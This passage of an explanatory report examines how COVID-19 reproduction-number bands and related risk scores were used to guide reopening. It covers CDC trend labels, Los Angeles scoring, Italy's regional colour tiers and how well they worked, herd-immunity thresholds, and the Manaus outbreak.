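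The only boundary in these scenarios is an R of 1, which avoids false precision but puts an R of 1.05 in the same category as an R of 3. For a government that had decided to reopen anyway, the useful question was how far R could rise above 1 and for how long. Merkel's figures addressed that question, unlike the three scenarios.

Meyer-Hermann and colleagues, who included the head of that group, distinguished their own scenarios mainly by the number of new daily infections a government aims for. They rejected holding infections just below the hospitals' limit at an R of 1, partly because the data are delayed. By the time a rise in R to 1.2 became visible, two or three weeks of growth would already have pushed infections over the limit.

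Dings and colleagues ran their simulator for each German state in October 2020. With R below 1, hospital beds appeared sufficient in every state. With R around 1.2, they expected bed occupancy to keep rising in some states over the next six to twelve weeks. They expected an earlier and steeper rise with R at 1.8. By the formula, infections grow 3.2 times as fast at 1.8 as at 1.2, so a level that infections reach in six to twelve weeks at 1.2 takes about two to four weeks at 1.8.

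The three values are examples, and the simulator's results do not show where between 1.2 and 1.8 a moderate problem becomes a severe one. The same value also represented a different change in each state. The estimated R ranged from 1.01 in Bavaria, where the middle scenario of 1.2 was a considerable worsening, to 1.39 in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, where it was an improvement. Ten of the 16 states were already above 1.2.

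### Bands based on the probability of growth

The CDC avoids choosing a harm by using only the boundary at 1. Its trend categories have these cut-offs:

| Category | Probability that R is above 1 |
|---|---|
| Growing | Over 90% |
| Likely growing | 75–90% |
| Not changing | 25–75% |
| Likely declining | 10–25% |
| Declining | Under 10% |

These categories measure how sure the agency is about the direction of the epidemic and give little information about its speed. Suppose one area has an estimated R of 1.05 with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11, and another has 1.3 with an interval from 0.3 to 2.3. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the first has a 95% probability of growth and the second 72%. The CDC would label the first "growing" and the second "not changing", even though the second may well be growing much faster. "Not changing" covers both areas that are probably stable and areas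 with too little data to tell. Bhatia and colleagues separated these two cases.

Larger areas usually have narrower intervals, so they can get a firm label from a weaker trend. On 10 May 2024 the CDC labelled the United States as a whole "growing", although 28 of its 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) were "not changing" and only 11 were "growing" or "likely growing".

That date comes from *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* (Richard, Susswein and colleagues, 2024). The paper evaluated the categories by comparing the labels the CDC published each week in summer 2024 with the final counts of emergency department visits, nationally and in New Mexico. In May, COVID-19 accounted for 0.3% of emergency visits nationally, and the raw data did not yet show a rise. The share reached 1.0% by early July and peaked at 2.6% in late August.

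New Mexico shows why the early label was useful. By 10 May, hospitals had reported 99 COVID-19 visits for the past seven days, compared with 130 in the reports a week earlier, so visits seemed to be falling. But the CDC's nowcast allowed for late reports, and its label was "growing". The final count for those seven days was 141.

The labels were less useful at the end of the wave. New Mexico's label changed to "declining" on 6 September, when reported visits had already dropped from 489 to 304 in a week. Richard and colleagues concluded that the label gave no early warning of the decline but did confirm that the drop was real, not the result of missing reports.

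The evidence for early warning is also weaker than it looks. COVID-19's share of emergency visits was higher on 5 July than on 10 May in every state with data for both dates, including all 11 that had a growth label on 10 May. Florida's share rose sixfold after a label of "not changing", and all eight states that were "declining" or "likely declining" in May were "growing" or "likely growing" by July. These are not errors, because the CDC doesn't claim that a label holds for eight weeks. But one summer wave in which the share rose everywhere can't be used to estimate how often growth labels are false alarms.

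The categories' main limitation for a reopening decision is the lack of a boundary above 1. If the intervals are narrow, plans with a projected R of 1.1 and 1.5 are both "growing", although the city in the running example would have 145 days under the first and 34 under the second. Like R, the categories also do not reflect the level of infection. The United States was "growing" in May 2024 at 0.3% of emergency visits and "declining" in September at 2.3%.

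### Combining R with the number of infections

In 2020 the city of Los Angeles adopted a score that combines the trend with the level. Kiamari, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Risk Estimation using a Time-varying SIR-model*, calculated the chance that an average resident would catch the virus in the next 24 hours, multiplied by 10,000:

score = 10,000 × K × (new reported cases) × R / N

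N is the population and K is the number of true infections per reported case, which Kiamari and colleagues took to be about three. Three cut-offs then divide the scores, with K removed, into green, yellow, orange and red. They left the cut-off values open, so each city has to choose its own.

They found that R in Los Angeles County was the same in early July 2020 as in the last week of March, but the score was higher in July because there were many more confirmed cases. Accounting for case numbers is an advantage over using bands based on R alone, but the comparison assumes that testing found the same share of infections in both months. If testing found a smaller share in March, the March score understated the risk.

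A score for tomorrow's risk is a poor guide to reopening, however. A city of one million with 100 true infections a day and an R of 1.5 scores 1.5, while a city of the same size with 1,000 a day and an R of 0.8 scores 8. Residents of the second city are more likely to catch the virus tomorrow, but infections there are falling, while the first city would reach a ceiling of 1,600 a day in 34 days. The score rises only in proportion to R, whereas infections several weeks ahead depend on R multiplied by itself many times.

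Public dashboards often used simpler rules. KQED described a scheme that eight American institutions agreed on in July 2020, with fixed cut-offs for daily new cases per 100,000 people: under 1 was green, 1 to 9 yellow, 10 to 24 orange, and 25 or more red. Danielle Allen, who helped develop it, said orange and red probably meant cases were rising fast. That may often have been true in July 2020, but a place where cases were falling from a large peak would also be red.

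The warning time under such a scheme depends on testing and on R. If the example city finds one infection in five, its 100 infections a day appear as 2 daily cases per 100,000, which is yellow. At an R of 1.5, the city turns red after 31 days, three days before infections reach the hospitals' ceiling. If testing found half of all infections, it would turn red two weeks before the ceiling. A label based only on current cases comes too late to stop fast growth unless the cut-offs are low or testing is very good.

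Covid Act Now, an American non-profit, displayed several measures together for every state and county. According to its *Data Definitions*, these included R (called "infection rate"), daily cases per 100,000, the share of positive tests, and hospital occupancy. It sorted places into low, medium, high and critical risk, and in December 2020 it added a fifth level, "extreme", for severe outbreaks. The new level applied to the overall rating and to cases per 100,000, which suggests that the old scale could no longer separate bad outbreaks from very bad ones. A scale for R is less likely to have this problem, because R stays in a fairly narrow range even when infections have multiplied many times over. Covid Act Now stopped updating its data in May 2024.

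By 2022 the CDC was using low, medium and high community levels that were not based on R. The levels combined new hospital admissions, the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients and new cases, with cases serving as the early warning. This method measures harm directly and needs no assumption about the generation interval, but admissions reflect infections from a week or more earlier. It is better suited to deciding on current precautions than to comparing reopening plans, because analysts would first have to project admissions under each plan.

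### Estimates that straddle a boundary

The uncertainty interval for R often spans more than one band. Suppose R in the example city is estimated at 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.3, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve. With boundaries of 1.12 and 1.39, R has a 59% probability of being in the low band, 41% of being in the medium band and under 1% of being in the high band. Reporting only the label "low" would leave out the substantial chance that R is in a higher band.

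If the city instead has 400 infections a day, the boundaries are 1.06 and 1.18. With the same estimate, R is now most likely to be in the medium band, but has a 35% chance of being in the low band and a 22% chance of being in the high one. Bands narrower than the interval around R cannot classify a place reliably, and the bands narrow as infections rise, so they are least reliable when the city is closest to its ceiling.

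Publishing the probability of each band helps, but rules tied to bands usually require a single label. Advisers can use the central estimate, which ignores the uncertainty, or the upper end of the interval, which is safer but gives places with poor data a high-risk label almost automatically. A more consistent rule weighs the harm of each mistake. If treating a high-risk plan as medium is four times as harmful as the reverse, the plan should get the high label whenever the probability of high risk exceeds one in five.

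For example, suppose the city with 100 infections a day expects its plan to raise infectious contact by 20%. The central estimate of R becomes 1.32, inside the medium band, but the probability that R is above 1.39 is 28%, so the plan is high risk by this rule. Officials may disagree about the factor of four, since it requires them to compare overcrowded hospitals with closed businesses and schools. Using the central estimate involves the same comparison, because it implicitly treats both mistakes as equally bad.

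### Keeping labels from flickering

A risk label can also change from day to day when transmission has barely changed. Duitsland Instituut reported that Germany's published R rose to 1.0 on a Monday in late April 2020 and was back at 0.9 on Tuesday. It had moved much further earlier that month, from 1.3 on 8 April to 1.2 a few days later and then to 0.7, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. By Merkel's figures, the projection for German hospitals changed in little more than a week from reaching their limit in June to never reaching it.

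Easter probably explains part of this drop. Some states reported no new cases on Good Friday, and the Helmholtz Initiative had advised the government on 13 April to base its decision on the data available on 10 April. Leaving out days with known reporting problems is a sensible first step, but analysts should set the rule for excluding days beforehand so that they can't discard inconvenient values.

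Health agencies can also wait to see whether a change lasts before they change the label. Tarrant County Public Health in Texas changed its COVID-19 transmission level only after the numbers had stayed in the new category for two consecutive days. The CDC identified places with a high or fast-rising number of cases as hotspots only if they met the conditions on at least three of the previous five days. If each day had an independent 20% chance of falling in the wrong category, the two-day rule would cut the chance of a false change on a given day to 4%, and the three-in-five rule would cut it to about 6%.

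The improvement for R would be smaller because successive estimates are not independent. With a seven-day window, today's estimate and yesterday's share six days of data, so one bad batch of reports can keep both in the wrong band. A waiting rule helps more if the wait is at least as long as the window, but infections can grow in the meantime. At an R of 1.5, they rise by 18% in two days and triple in two weeks. Two weeks is also a third of the 42 days that define high risk in the example.

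Separate boundaries for moving up and down avoid some of this delay. The city could move from low to medium as soon as R exceeds 1.12, but return to low only when R falls below 1.05. Once the city is at medium, small movements around 1.12 would not change the label. The city would react faster to growth than to improvement, which makes sense if a late restriction does more damage than a late reopening.

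Another option is to smooth the estimate itself. The CDC's current model fits smooth curves, so small changes in emergency visits don't cause large swings in R. Dings and colleagues used the whole history of cases, hospital stays and deaths, and let R change only on certain dates. Their values fluctuated less than those of the Robert Koch Institute, which relied on the most recent eight days. But their model was slow to pick up new growth. It eventually estimated that R had risen from 0.95 to 1.23 on 4 September 2020, but the rise was missing from the report of 23 September and first appeared in the report of 7 October, nearly five weeks after it began.

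## Italy's use of R bands to set regional restrictions

In November 2020, Italy wrote bands of R into law. Each of its 21 regions and autonomous provinces (called regions here) got a colour that depended partly on its R, and the colour determined whether shops and restaurants there could open.

The bands came from a plan for autumn and winter by the health ministry, the national health institute (Istituto Superiore di Sanità, or ISS) and other bodies. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Prevention and response to Covid19 in Italy* (2020) gives the four scenarios in English:

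| Scenario | Regional R | Situation | Time until health services are overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1 for less than a month at a time | Localized outbreaks, few cases | None given |
| 2 | 1 to 1.25 | Widespread transmission that hospitals can manage for now | At least 2–4 months |
| 3 | 1.25 to 1.5 | Widespread transmission that may strain hospitals | 2–3 months |
| 4 | Above 1.5 | Uncontrolled transmission | 1–1.5 months |

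The times are consistent with each other. By the time-to-capacity formula, if an R of 1.5 leads to overload in six weeks, an R of 1.25 does so in about 11 weeks. But the times also assume a certain number of infections at the start, and the plan linked them only to R.

By late October 2020, a region could be much closer to a hospital bed shortage than its scenario suggested. Ministero della Salute and ISS's *Monitoraggio Fase 2* (2020), a weekly report with data up to 25 October, found that new cases had nearly doubled in a week, from 52,960 to 100,446. Only five regions were in scenario 4, but 15 had a more than 50% chance of passing a critical level of bed occupancy within a month. The critical levels were 30% of intensive care beds and 40% of ward beds, so passing them did not mean that hospitals were full. One of the 15 regions, Abruzzo, was in scenario 1. Valle d'Aosta was also in scenario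 1, with an R of 0.92, although it had the most new cases per person in the country and COVID-19 patients already occupied 59% of its ward beds.

### Which end of the interval counts

The plan required R to be "significantly" within a range, meaning the whole 95% interval had to lie inside it. Taken literally, this rule leaves many regions without a scenario. Abruzzo, for example, counted as scenario 3, but its R in a later estimate was 1.51, with an interval from 1.41 to 1.62, which fits neither scenario 3 nor scenario 4.

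In practice, the lower end of the interval for R determined a region's scenario. ISS's *Monitoraggio Fase 2* from March 2021 put Campania in scenario 4 because its lower limit was above 1.5, and Piedmont in scenario 3 because its lower limit was above 1.25. All 21 labels in the October 2020 report follow the same rule. Of the 12 regions in scenarios 2 and 3 that week, only four had their whole interval inside their scenario's range.

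| Region, October 2020 | R | 95% interval | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marche | 1.35 | 1.20–1.50 | 2 |
| Liguria | 1.35 | 1.29–1.43 | 3 |
| Molise | 2.10 | 1.44–2.78 | 3 |
| Emilia-Romagna | 1.60 | 1.53–1.66 | 4 |

Marche and Liguria had the same estimated R, but Marche was in a lower scenario because its estimate was less precise. Molise had the highest estimated R in Italy and was still not in scenario 4. If its estimate followed a bell curve, there was a 96% probability that its R was above 1.5, compared with about 57% for Abruzzo, where R was estimated at 1.51.

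Under this rule, a region moved up only when the probability that R exceeded the boundary was at least 97.5%. Weighing the harm of each mistake, as described in the previous section, justifies that threshold only if a needless restriction is 39 times as harmful as failing to impose a needed one. Probably no one in the Italian government held this view. The rule did protect small regions from restrictions based on a few cases. Molise's R had dropped to 0.94 in the report with data to 18 November, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano, so waiting did no obvious harm there.

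Italy's national R for 8–21 October was 1.70, well inside scenario 4, but its lower limit was 1.49, just below the scenario 4 threshold of 1.5. The ministry and ISS described the country as being in scenario 3 and moving towards scenario 4. A lower limit 0.01 higher could have changed that classification.

### The weekly risk rating

The second input was a weekly risk rating that ISS had produced since May 2020. Riccardo, Guzzetta and colleagues (2021) explain in *COVID-19 response* that they adapted the rating from an ECDC tool that combines the probability of a threat with its impact.

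For each region, analysts answered three yes-or-no questions about probability (whether transmission was increasing and getting out of control) and three about impact (whether hospitals could cope). Two questions in each set used numerical indicators, such as the trend in cases, whether R was above 1, and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The third in each set relied on what the regional authorities declared. Analysts combined the two results into a risk rating of low, moderate or high, with an extra category for moderate-risk regions that were likely to become high-risk.

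Analysts then checked what Riccardo and colleagues call resilience, the ability of public health services to keep testing and tracing. The indicators included the number of contact tracers and the share of cases they had fully investigated. Several alerts at once raised the risk rating by one level. ISS treated a region as high risk if its data were too incomplete to assess.

The resilience step could change a region's overall rating, as it did in Lombardy. In late October, Lombardy and Emilia-Romagna were both in scenario 4, with a moderate rating for transmission and a low one for impact. Both had a resilience alert because a rising share of their tests were positive. Lombardy had a second alert because it was investigating too few cases. The second alert raised Lombardy's overall rating to high, while Emilia-Romagna's stayed moderate.

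The ratings also depended on the regions' own declarations. Only Calabria and Sicily were rated high for transmission that week, both because they had declared that local measures could no longer control it. Lombardy had an R of 2.01 and 30,034 new cases, but had made no such declaration. Once the rating could lead to business closures, regional governments had a reason to delay such a declaration.

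### From two inputs to three colours

Italy's regional tiers began on 6 November 2020. *The Traffic Light Approach* (Paroni, D'Apice and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the rule. A region with high or very high risk was red if it was in scenario 4 and orange if it was in scenario 3. A region in scenario 1 or 2 was yellow, whatever its risk rating.

Yellow regions had a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., distance learning in high schools, and no restaurant service after 6 p.m. In orange regions, restaurants could sell only takeaway food, and people could not leave their municipality without a valid reason. Red regions added an all-day stay-at-home order and closed all non-essential shops.

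A region needed both a high R and a high risk rating to leave the yellow tier. The rule would have made Calabria, Lombardy and Piedmont red and four other regions orange if it had been applied to the data from late October, before the tiers existed. Emilia-Romagna would have been yellow despite an R of 1.6, because its risk rating was only moderate. Blitz Quotidiano reported in mid-November that Lombardy was red and that Emilia-Romagna was only then becoming orange. By that point, seven regions were red, nine were orange and five were yellow. In the week of 6 December, one was red, eight were orange and twelve were yellow.

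The rule handled missing data badly. ISS treated a region with poor data as high risk, but missing data could also lower the estimate of R, and a low R kept the region yellow regardless of its risk rating. In Basilicata, the share of symptomatic cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from 93% to 7% in one week of October. The region's estimated R was 0.83, which put it in scenario 1. In the report with data to 18 November, the estimate was 1.46, even though the national R had fallen from 1.70 to 1.18, so the October value was probably an artefact of the missing data. Basilicata had already turned orange on 11 November. Its president told reporters that the rise in infections made the change inevitable, according to Quotidiano di Ragusa's *Covid Italia, 5 nuove regioni diventano zone arancione* (2020).

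In November, a region with an R of 1.2 also stayed yellow, under the loosest rules, while its infections grew, because stricter rules applied only once the lower limit reached 1.25. The government tightened the rule in early 2021. According to AgroToday, a lower limit above 1 now made a region orange, unless its risk was low, and a lower limit above 1.25 made it red.

### What the tiers changed

Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities*, compared Italy's 107 provinces before and after the tiers began. They used Google's phone location data for movement and cases by date of first symptoms for R. Movement is relative to January and early February 2020, and the grouping by colour for R and hospital admissions uses the strictest tier that each area reached:

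| | National rules, before 6 November | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to shops and leisure venues | −21% | −30% | −47% | −55% |
| Visits to workplaces | −17% | −23% | −28% | −33% |
| Time spent at home | +7% | +11% | +15% | +17% |
| R, 19–25 November | – | 0.95–1.02 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Provinces with R below 1 | – | 10 of 20 | 33 of 41 | 42 of 46 |

Compared with the week before the tiers took effect, R fell by 27–38% in orange areas and 36–45% in red ones. In yellow areas it fell by 13–19% in most models, but by only 7% in the one that used regional instead of provincial data. The ranges come from several models, which differ in how they group the provinces and in the serial interval they assume. Even the red tier was milder than the spring lockdown, when visits to shops and leisure venues dropped by more than 75%.

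Manica and colleagues projected hospital admissions for 6–25 November by holding each region's R at its value from the week before the tiers. They projected 68,880 admissions, but hospitals admitted 44,350 patients. Manica and colleagues conclude that the fall in transmission prevented about 24,500 admissions, or 36% of the projected total.

That number probably overstates the tiers' effect. The government had tightened national rules three times in October, most recently with closures from 26 October. Manica and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have contributed, but expect little effect on their conclusions because most of the fall in R comes within about two weeks of a restriction. If so, the October closures were still taking effect during the baseline week of 30 October to 5 November, and R would have kept falling for some days without any tiers.

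The weekly reports also suggest that national R was falling before the first region turned red. It fell from 1.72 to 1.43 between two successive reports in November. If the second had the same delay as the October report, it covered a fortnight that ended around 4 November, before any region was red.

The study had no comparison group without tiers, so it cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of people's own caution. Immunity played a small part, since Manica and colleagues estimate that about 3% of susceptible people caught the virus during the study period. Yellow provinces next to red regions may have benefited from their neighbours' restrictions. Red regions also started with a higher R, and estimates that are high partly by chance tend to fall afterwards whatever the government does.

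Comparing the colours with each other avoids some of these problems, because the October rules applied everywhere. Based on the midpoint of each range, R fell about 30% more in red areas than it would have if it had declined as it did in yellow areas. The step from orange to red seems to have had less effect. In a model that allowed for changes of tier during the study, R settled at 0.80 in orange areas and 0.77 in red areas.

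The same model gives a rough contact multiplier for reopening. R settled at 0.95 under yellow restrictions, so moving from red to yellow would multiply R by about 1.23 and leave it just below 1. That would leave little margin even if lifting the rules exactly reversed the effect of introducing them, and other countries' experience makes this doubtful. An R just below 1 is consistent with Italy's deaths, which stayed at about 0.8 per 100,000 people a day throughout January 2021 instead of continuing to fall.

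### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint was that the data were old. According to Manica and colleagues, R at each assessment described the situation 14 days earlier. The ministry and ISS based their 30 October report on cases notified between 19 and 25 October, and they thought many of these people had caught the virus at the beginning of the month.

On 17 November, in *The risk assessment system* (2020), the ISS denied that its data were obsolete. It argued that it analysed consolidated data from the previous week, that some delay between infection and report is unavoidable, and that R and the 30-day projections of hospital beds are forward-looking. This is a reasonable defence of the rating as a guide to the trend, but it is less convincing for a rule that closes shops when R crosses 1.5, because R can cross that threshold and return before the estimate is published. Later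 that month, Blitz Quotidiano noted that Piedmont was still red although none of its provinces had an R high enough to justify it.

ISS later also published a faster measure, an "augmented" R that included partly complete data. ISS's *Press Release N°56/2021 COVID-19* (2021) reports a usual R of 0.96 for 6–19 October 2021 and an augmented R of 1.14 on 19 October. These values fell on opposite sides of the epidemic threshold of 1, so a government using them would have had to choose between an older estimate and a less complete one.

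Risk ratings were also unstable in small regions. In a June 2020 report, ISS (2020) rated Basilicata as moderate risk on the basis of two new cases, and Calabria on the basis of three. Such ratings rose with a single cluster and fell once health workers contained it. Riccardo and colleagues say that experts misread these ratings as false alarms, and that they were consistent with the data. Both views are reasonable, since two linked cases can be the start of an outbreak, but people soon stop heeding warnings that are so often followed by no outbreak. The colour rule largely removed this problem because a small cluster could not push a region out of yellow unless R was also clearly above 1.25.

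Critics also found the system, with its 21 indicators, 16 of them compulsory, too complex. ISS replied that an overloaded health service produces incomplete data, so it is safer to check several sources against each other. Paroni and colleagues objected more specifically that the official documents did not state which indicators answered which questions, and that the rules were scattered across several decrees and plans. An outsider therefore could not work out a region's colour from the published figures, and adding indicators does not solve that. On the day ISS published its defence, the Conferenza delle Regioni (2020), which represents the regional governments, asked for each classification to come with reasons.

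Some critics attacked the whole system for using R. Riccardo and colleagues answer that R had very limited weight. That is true of the risk rating, where R was one indicator among many. But R had more weight in the colours, because a region could turn orange or red only if its scenario was high enough, and the scenario depended on R.

Writing the system into law made it harder to correct. A ministerial decree of April 2020 defined the indicators, so ISS could not change them without a new decree. When experts lost confidence in the ratings for small regions, its staff could only explain the results better. The government moved the boundaries for the colours in early 2021, but every correction needed a political decision. The advantage was that regions could see in advance which values of R would bring restrictions, and a minister had less freedom to favour one region over another.

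The law did not end disputes about who decides. Abruzzo was red until 5 December 2020, when its regional government declared it orange, but the national government did not allow the change until 12 December. The Conferenza delle Regioni also asked the state to extend compensation to businesses that had to close under a regional order. Without this compensation, a region that wanted stricter rules had a financial reason to wait for the national government to impose them.

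Interest groups brought numerous lawsuits over the ratings, but by November 2021 none had led to a revision of a published rating. The courts were not testing whether the ratings had predictive value. Riccardo and colleagues report that the controversy subsided after May 2021, when the ratings stopped determining restrictions.

### Why the warnings are hard to score

ISS carried out 71 weekly assessments between 4 May 2020 and 24 September 2021. Riccardo and colleagues conclude that these reliably showed when and where demand for health care would rise rapidly within three weeks unless control measures increased. They support this with graphs that compare each region's rating with its later severe and fatal infections, not with a count of correct and false warnings. Most of these researchers worked for the institutions that ran the system.

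The condition in their claim makes such a count difficult. From November 2020, a high rating in a region with a high R led to new restrictions, so the situation that the warning described did not arise. The hospital figures from Manica and colleagues show the effect:

| Strictest tier reached | Projected admissions per 100,000 at a fixed R | Observed admissions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 74.7 | 62.7 |
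| Orange | 105.3 | 66.3 |
| Red | 139.5 | 83.8 |

In the projection, red regions had 87% more admissions per person than yellow ones, but in reality they had 34% more. If scored as forecasts, the colours would separate the regions only weakly, and their score would be worse the better the restrictions worked. Scoring the colours against the projection instead doesn't solve this, because the projection assumes that R would have stayed constant.

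If admissions fell after a high rating, the restrictions may have worked or the alarm may have been false. Missed warnings are easier to identify because yellow, the loosest tier, did little to alter the outcome. If a yellow region's hospitals filled up, the rating was wrong. The months before November 2020 allow a somewhat fairer test of false alarms, because a high rating did not yet trigger restrictions automatically. But regional authorities were already using the ratings informally to decide how to respond, and for much of that period infections were too few to threaten any hospital.

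## When immunity is unknown

In spring 2020, reduced contact explained nearly all of a low R in Europe. Later in the pandemic, or in places with a worse first wave, immunity could explain much of it too. Analysts cannot separate the two from R alone, because it depends only on the product of infectious contact (c) and the susceptible fraction (s) in the formula from the first section:

R = R0 × c × s

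Suppose R0 is 3 and R is 0.8 today. Everyone may be susceptible, with contact at 27% of normal, or 60% may be susceptible, with contact at 44%. The two populations differ only once contact changes:

| Change in contact | R if everyone is susceptible | R if 60% are susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rises by half | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rises by a tenth of normal contact | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Returns fully to normal | 3.0 | 1.8 |

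A contact multiplier raises R by the same factor in both populations, so advisers who are confident that contact will rise by half don't need to know how many people are immune. They need that number if the plan adds a fixed amount of contact or aims for a set level, such as normal life. The gap between the two columns is 0.12 when contact rises by a tenth of its normal level and 1.2 for a full return to normal, so immunity matters most for large reopenings. Even the 0.12 gap can matter, because the two values lie on opposite sides of 1.

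In *Integrated vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions based strategies in Ontario, Canada*, Betti, Bragazzi and colleagues (2021) used the same formula to compare dates for lifting restrictions during the vaccine rollout. They fitted their model to three months of reported cases. Calculating s from cases requires knowing what share of infections tests detect. They estimated this share at 0.0004 for mild infections, with a margin of error of 0.002, five times the estimate. The case data therefore gave very little information about how many people in Ontario were already immune.

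### Depletion during a wave

A fixed-R projection also leaves out depletion of susceptible people, the fall in s during the projected wave. If contact stays the same, growth stops once a share 1 − 1/R of the people susceptible at the start has been infected.

For the city of one million, with 100 infections a day and a ceiling of 1,600, the next table assumes that everyone is susceptible at first:

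| R at the start | Infected before the fixed-R path reaches the ceiling | Infected when growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.9% | 9% |
| 1.25 | 3.4% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 1.1% | 50% |

At an R of 1.5, fewer than 2% of residents catch the virus before infections reach the ceiling. By then R has fallen only to 1.47, and the depletion of susceptible people has delayed reaching the ceiling by about half a day. The error from holding R fixed becomes large later, and by day 83 the projected total of infections exceeds the city's population.

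Existing immunity makes the susceptible population shrink faster in percentage terms. If R is 1.5 and only 60% of the city is susceptible, the same number of infections uses up 3.1% of the susceptible people, compared with 1.8% if everyone is susceptible. Growth then stops after 20% of residents have caught the virus instead of 33%. Two cities with the same R today can therefore have waves of very different sizes.

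The latest estimate of R already reflects immunity from past infections, so a correction should cover only future infections. In their four-week forecasts, Bhatia and colleagues therefore first calculated what R would be if the whole population were susceptible, then reduced it for each day of the forecast. The accuracy of this method is limited by their estimate of current immunity, but an error in that estimate usually has little effect over four weeks.

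### The herd immunity threshold

The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for R to be 1 under normal contact. If everyone is equally likely to catch and pass on the virus, it equals 1 − 1/R0, or 67% for an R0 of 3. In the population with 60% susceptible, only 40% are immune, so R would rise to 1.8 if contact returned to normal.

*Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* warns that an epidemic doesn't end when it reaches the herd immunity threshold. Many people are still infectious at that point, and although each round of infection is smaller than the last, the remaining rounds together can infect a large share of the population. For an R0 of 2.5 to 3.0, *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (Buss, Prete and colleagues, 2020) puts the threshold at 60–67% and the final share infected in an uncontrolled epidemic at 89–94%.

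People are not all alike, however, and this lowers the threshold for immunity gained through infection. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, divided a population into six age groups and three levels of social activity. Half of each age group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. They ran an epidemic under restrictions, lifted the restrictions at the end and looked for the smallest first wave that prevented a second. With an R0 of 2.5, the threshold was:

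| Population | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 60% |
| Age groups only | 56% |
| Activity levels only | 46% |
| Age groups and activity levels | 43% |

Very active people are more likely to catch the virus and, once infected, pass it to more people. With these activity levels, the most active quarter of the population accounts for 64% of R. If only that quarter became immune, R would fall from 2.5 to 0.9. Infection also immunises less active people, but it reaches active people first. In the model, 72% of very active people aged 20–39 caught the virus in the first wave, compared with 27% of the least active. A vaccine given at random doesn't favour active people, so the higher threshold of 60% still applies.

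Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and call the 43% an illustration rather than a best estimate. They also found that the strictest restrictions, lifted all at once on 30 June, led to a large second wave and more total infections than moderate restrictions. Lifting restrictions gradually can avoid this.

Other models gave much lower thresholds. Gomes and colleagues let susceptibility vary continuously from person to person. *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) later derived explicit formulas for the threshold in such models. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an opinion paper, cited a model of this kind with a threshold of 10–20%. If that was right, many cities had already passed the threshold in spring 2020 and could have reopened fully.

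Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, explain how such a low threshold could seem right for a while. For a common type of variation between people, they replace s in the formula with s to the power λ:

R = R0 × c × s^λ

The number λ is 1 if everyone is alike and rises as differences in susceptibility grow, especially if the people most likely to catch the virus also infect the most others. In the example with an R0 of 3 and 40% of people immune, the effect is large:

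| λ | Herd immunity threshold | R after a full return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 42% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.4 |

Tkachenko and colleagues estimated a λ of 4 to 5 from the first wave in New York, Chicago and the worst-hit US states. But they put the long-term value at only about 2, because people's social lives change. Someone who went to many parties in March may stay at home in autumn, while a cautious person starts going out. The most active people are then no longer the ones the first wave made immune, so R rises even though nobody has lost their immunity. They expected almost no second wave in New York that summer, even if the city lifted all restrictions, but warned that later waves were possible. New York had a large one the following winter.

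The short-term estimate may be too high. People were probably more careful in places where many had died, which would lower R just as a high λ would. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, accept that variation dampens epidemics but call it "almost impossible to measure or quantify". *Basic concepts for the Kermack and McKendrick model with static heterogeneity* (2023), which makes the mathematics of fixed differences between people more rigorous, concludes that explaining real waves would probably require differences that change over time. Advisers can't choose λ from theory, so a plan that is safe only if λ is 4 can't be considered safe.

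### Manaus

Manaus, a Brazilian city of over two million people, showed the risk of relying on estimated immunity. Its first wave peaked in early May 2020, when deaths were 4.5 times the normal level. Cases then fell for months even though the city relaxed its restrictions, which suggested that immunity was limiting transmission.

Buss and colleagues tested blood donors for antibodies. After adjusting for test errors, age and sex, they estimated that 52.5% of donors had antibodies in June. The share testing positive fell to 25.8% in October because antibodies fade, so the test missed more past infections. In patients tested twice, the antibody signal halved about every 106 days. After correcting for this decline, they estimated that 66% of the population had been infected by July and 76% (interval 67% to 98%) by October.

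The correction's weak point is its assumption that there were few new infections in July and August, which Buss and colleagues used to estimate how fast donors stopped testing positive. They advised caution about the result. Whether to use the correction matters because, with an R0 of 3, the uncorrected October figure implies an R of 2.2 after a full return to normal, and the corrected figure implies 0.7.

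A second wave peaked around New Year 2021, as a new variant called Gamma spread. There are several possible explanations, and the formula shows that quite different ones lead to the same R under normal contact:

| Assumption | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| 76% immune, original virus | 3 × 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Only 52% immune | 3 × 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 76% infected, but 30% of them susceptible again | 3 × 0.47 | 1.4 |
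| 76% immune, variant twice as transmissible | 6 × 0.24 | 1.4 |

The first possibility is that Buss and colleagues overestimated immunity. Blood donors are not a random sample, and a household survey in June had found antibodies in only 14% of people, although it was small and used a less sensitive test. *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* estimated from a model that 77% of the city had been infected by 23 May 2021, after both waves. If that is right, the figure for October 2020 must have been well below 76%. The 77% estimate is also uncertain, because hospitals in Manaus treated many critically ill patients from the rest of the state.

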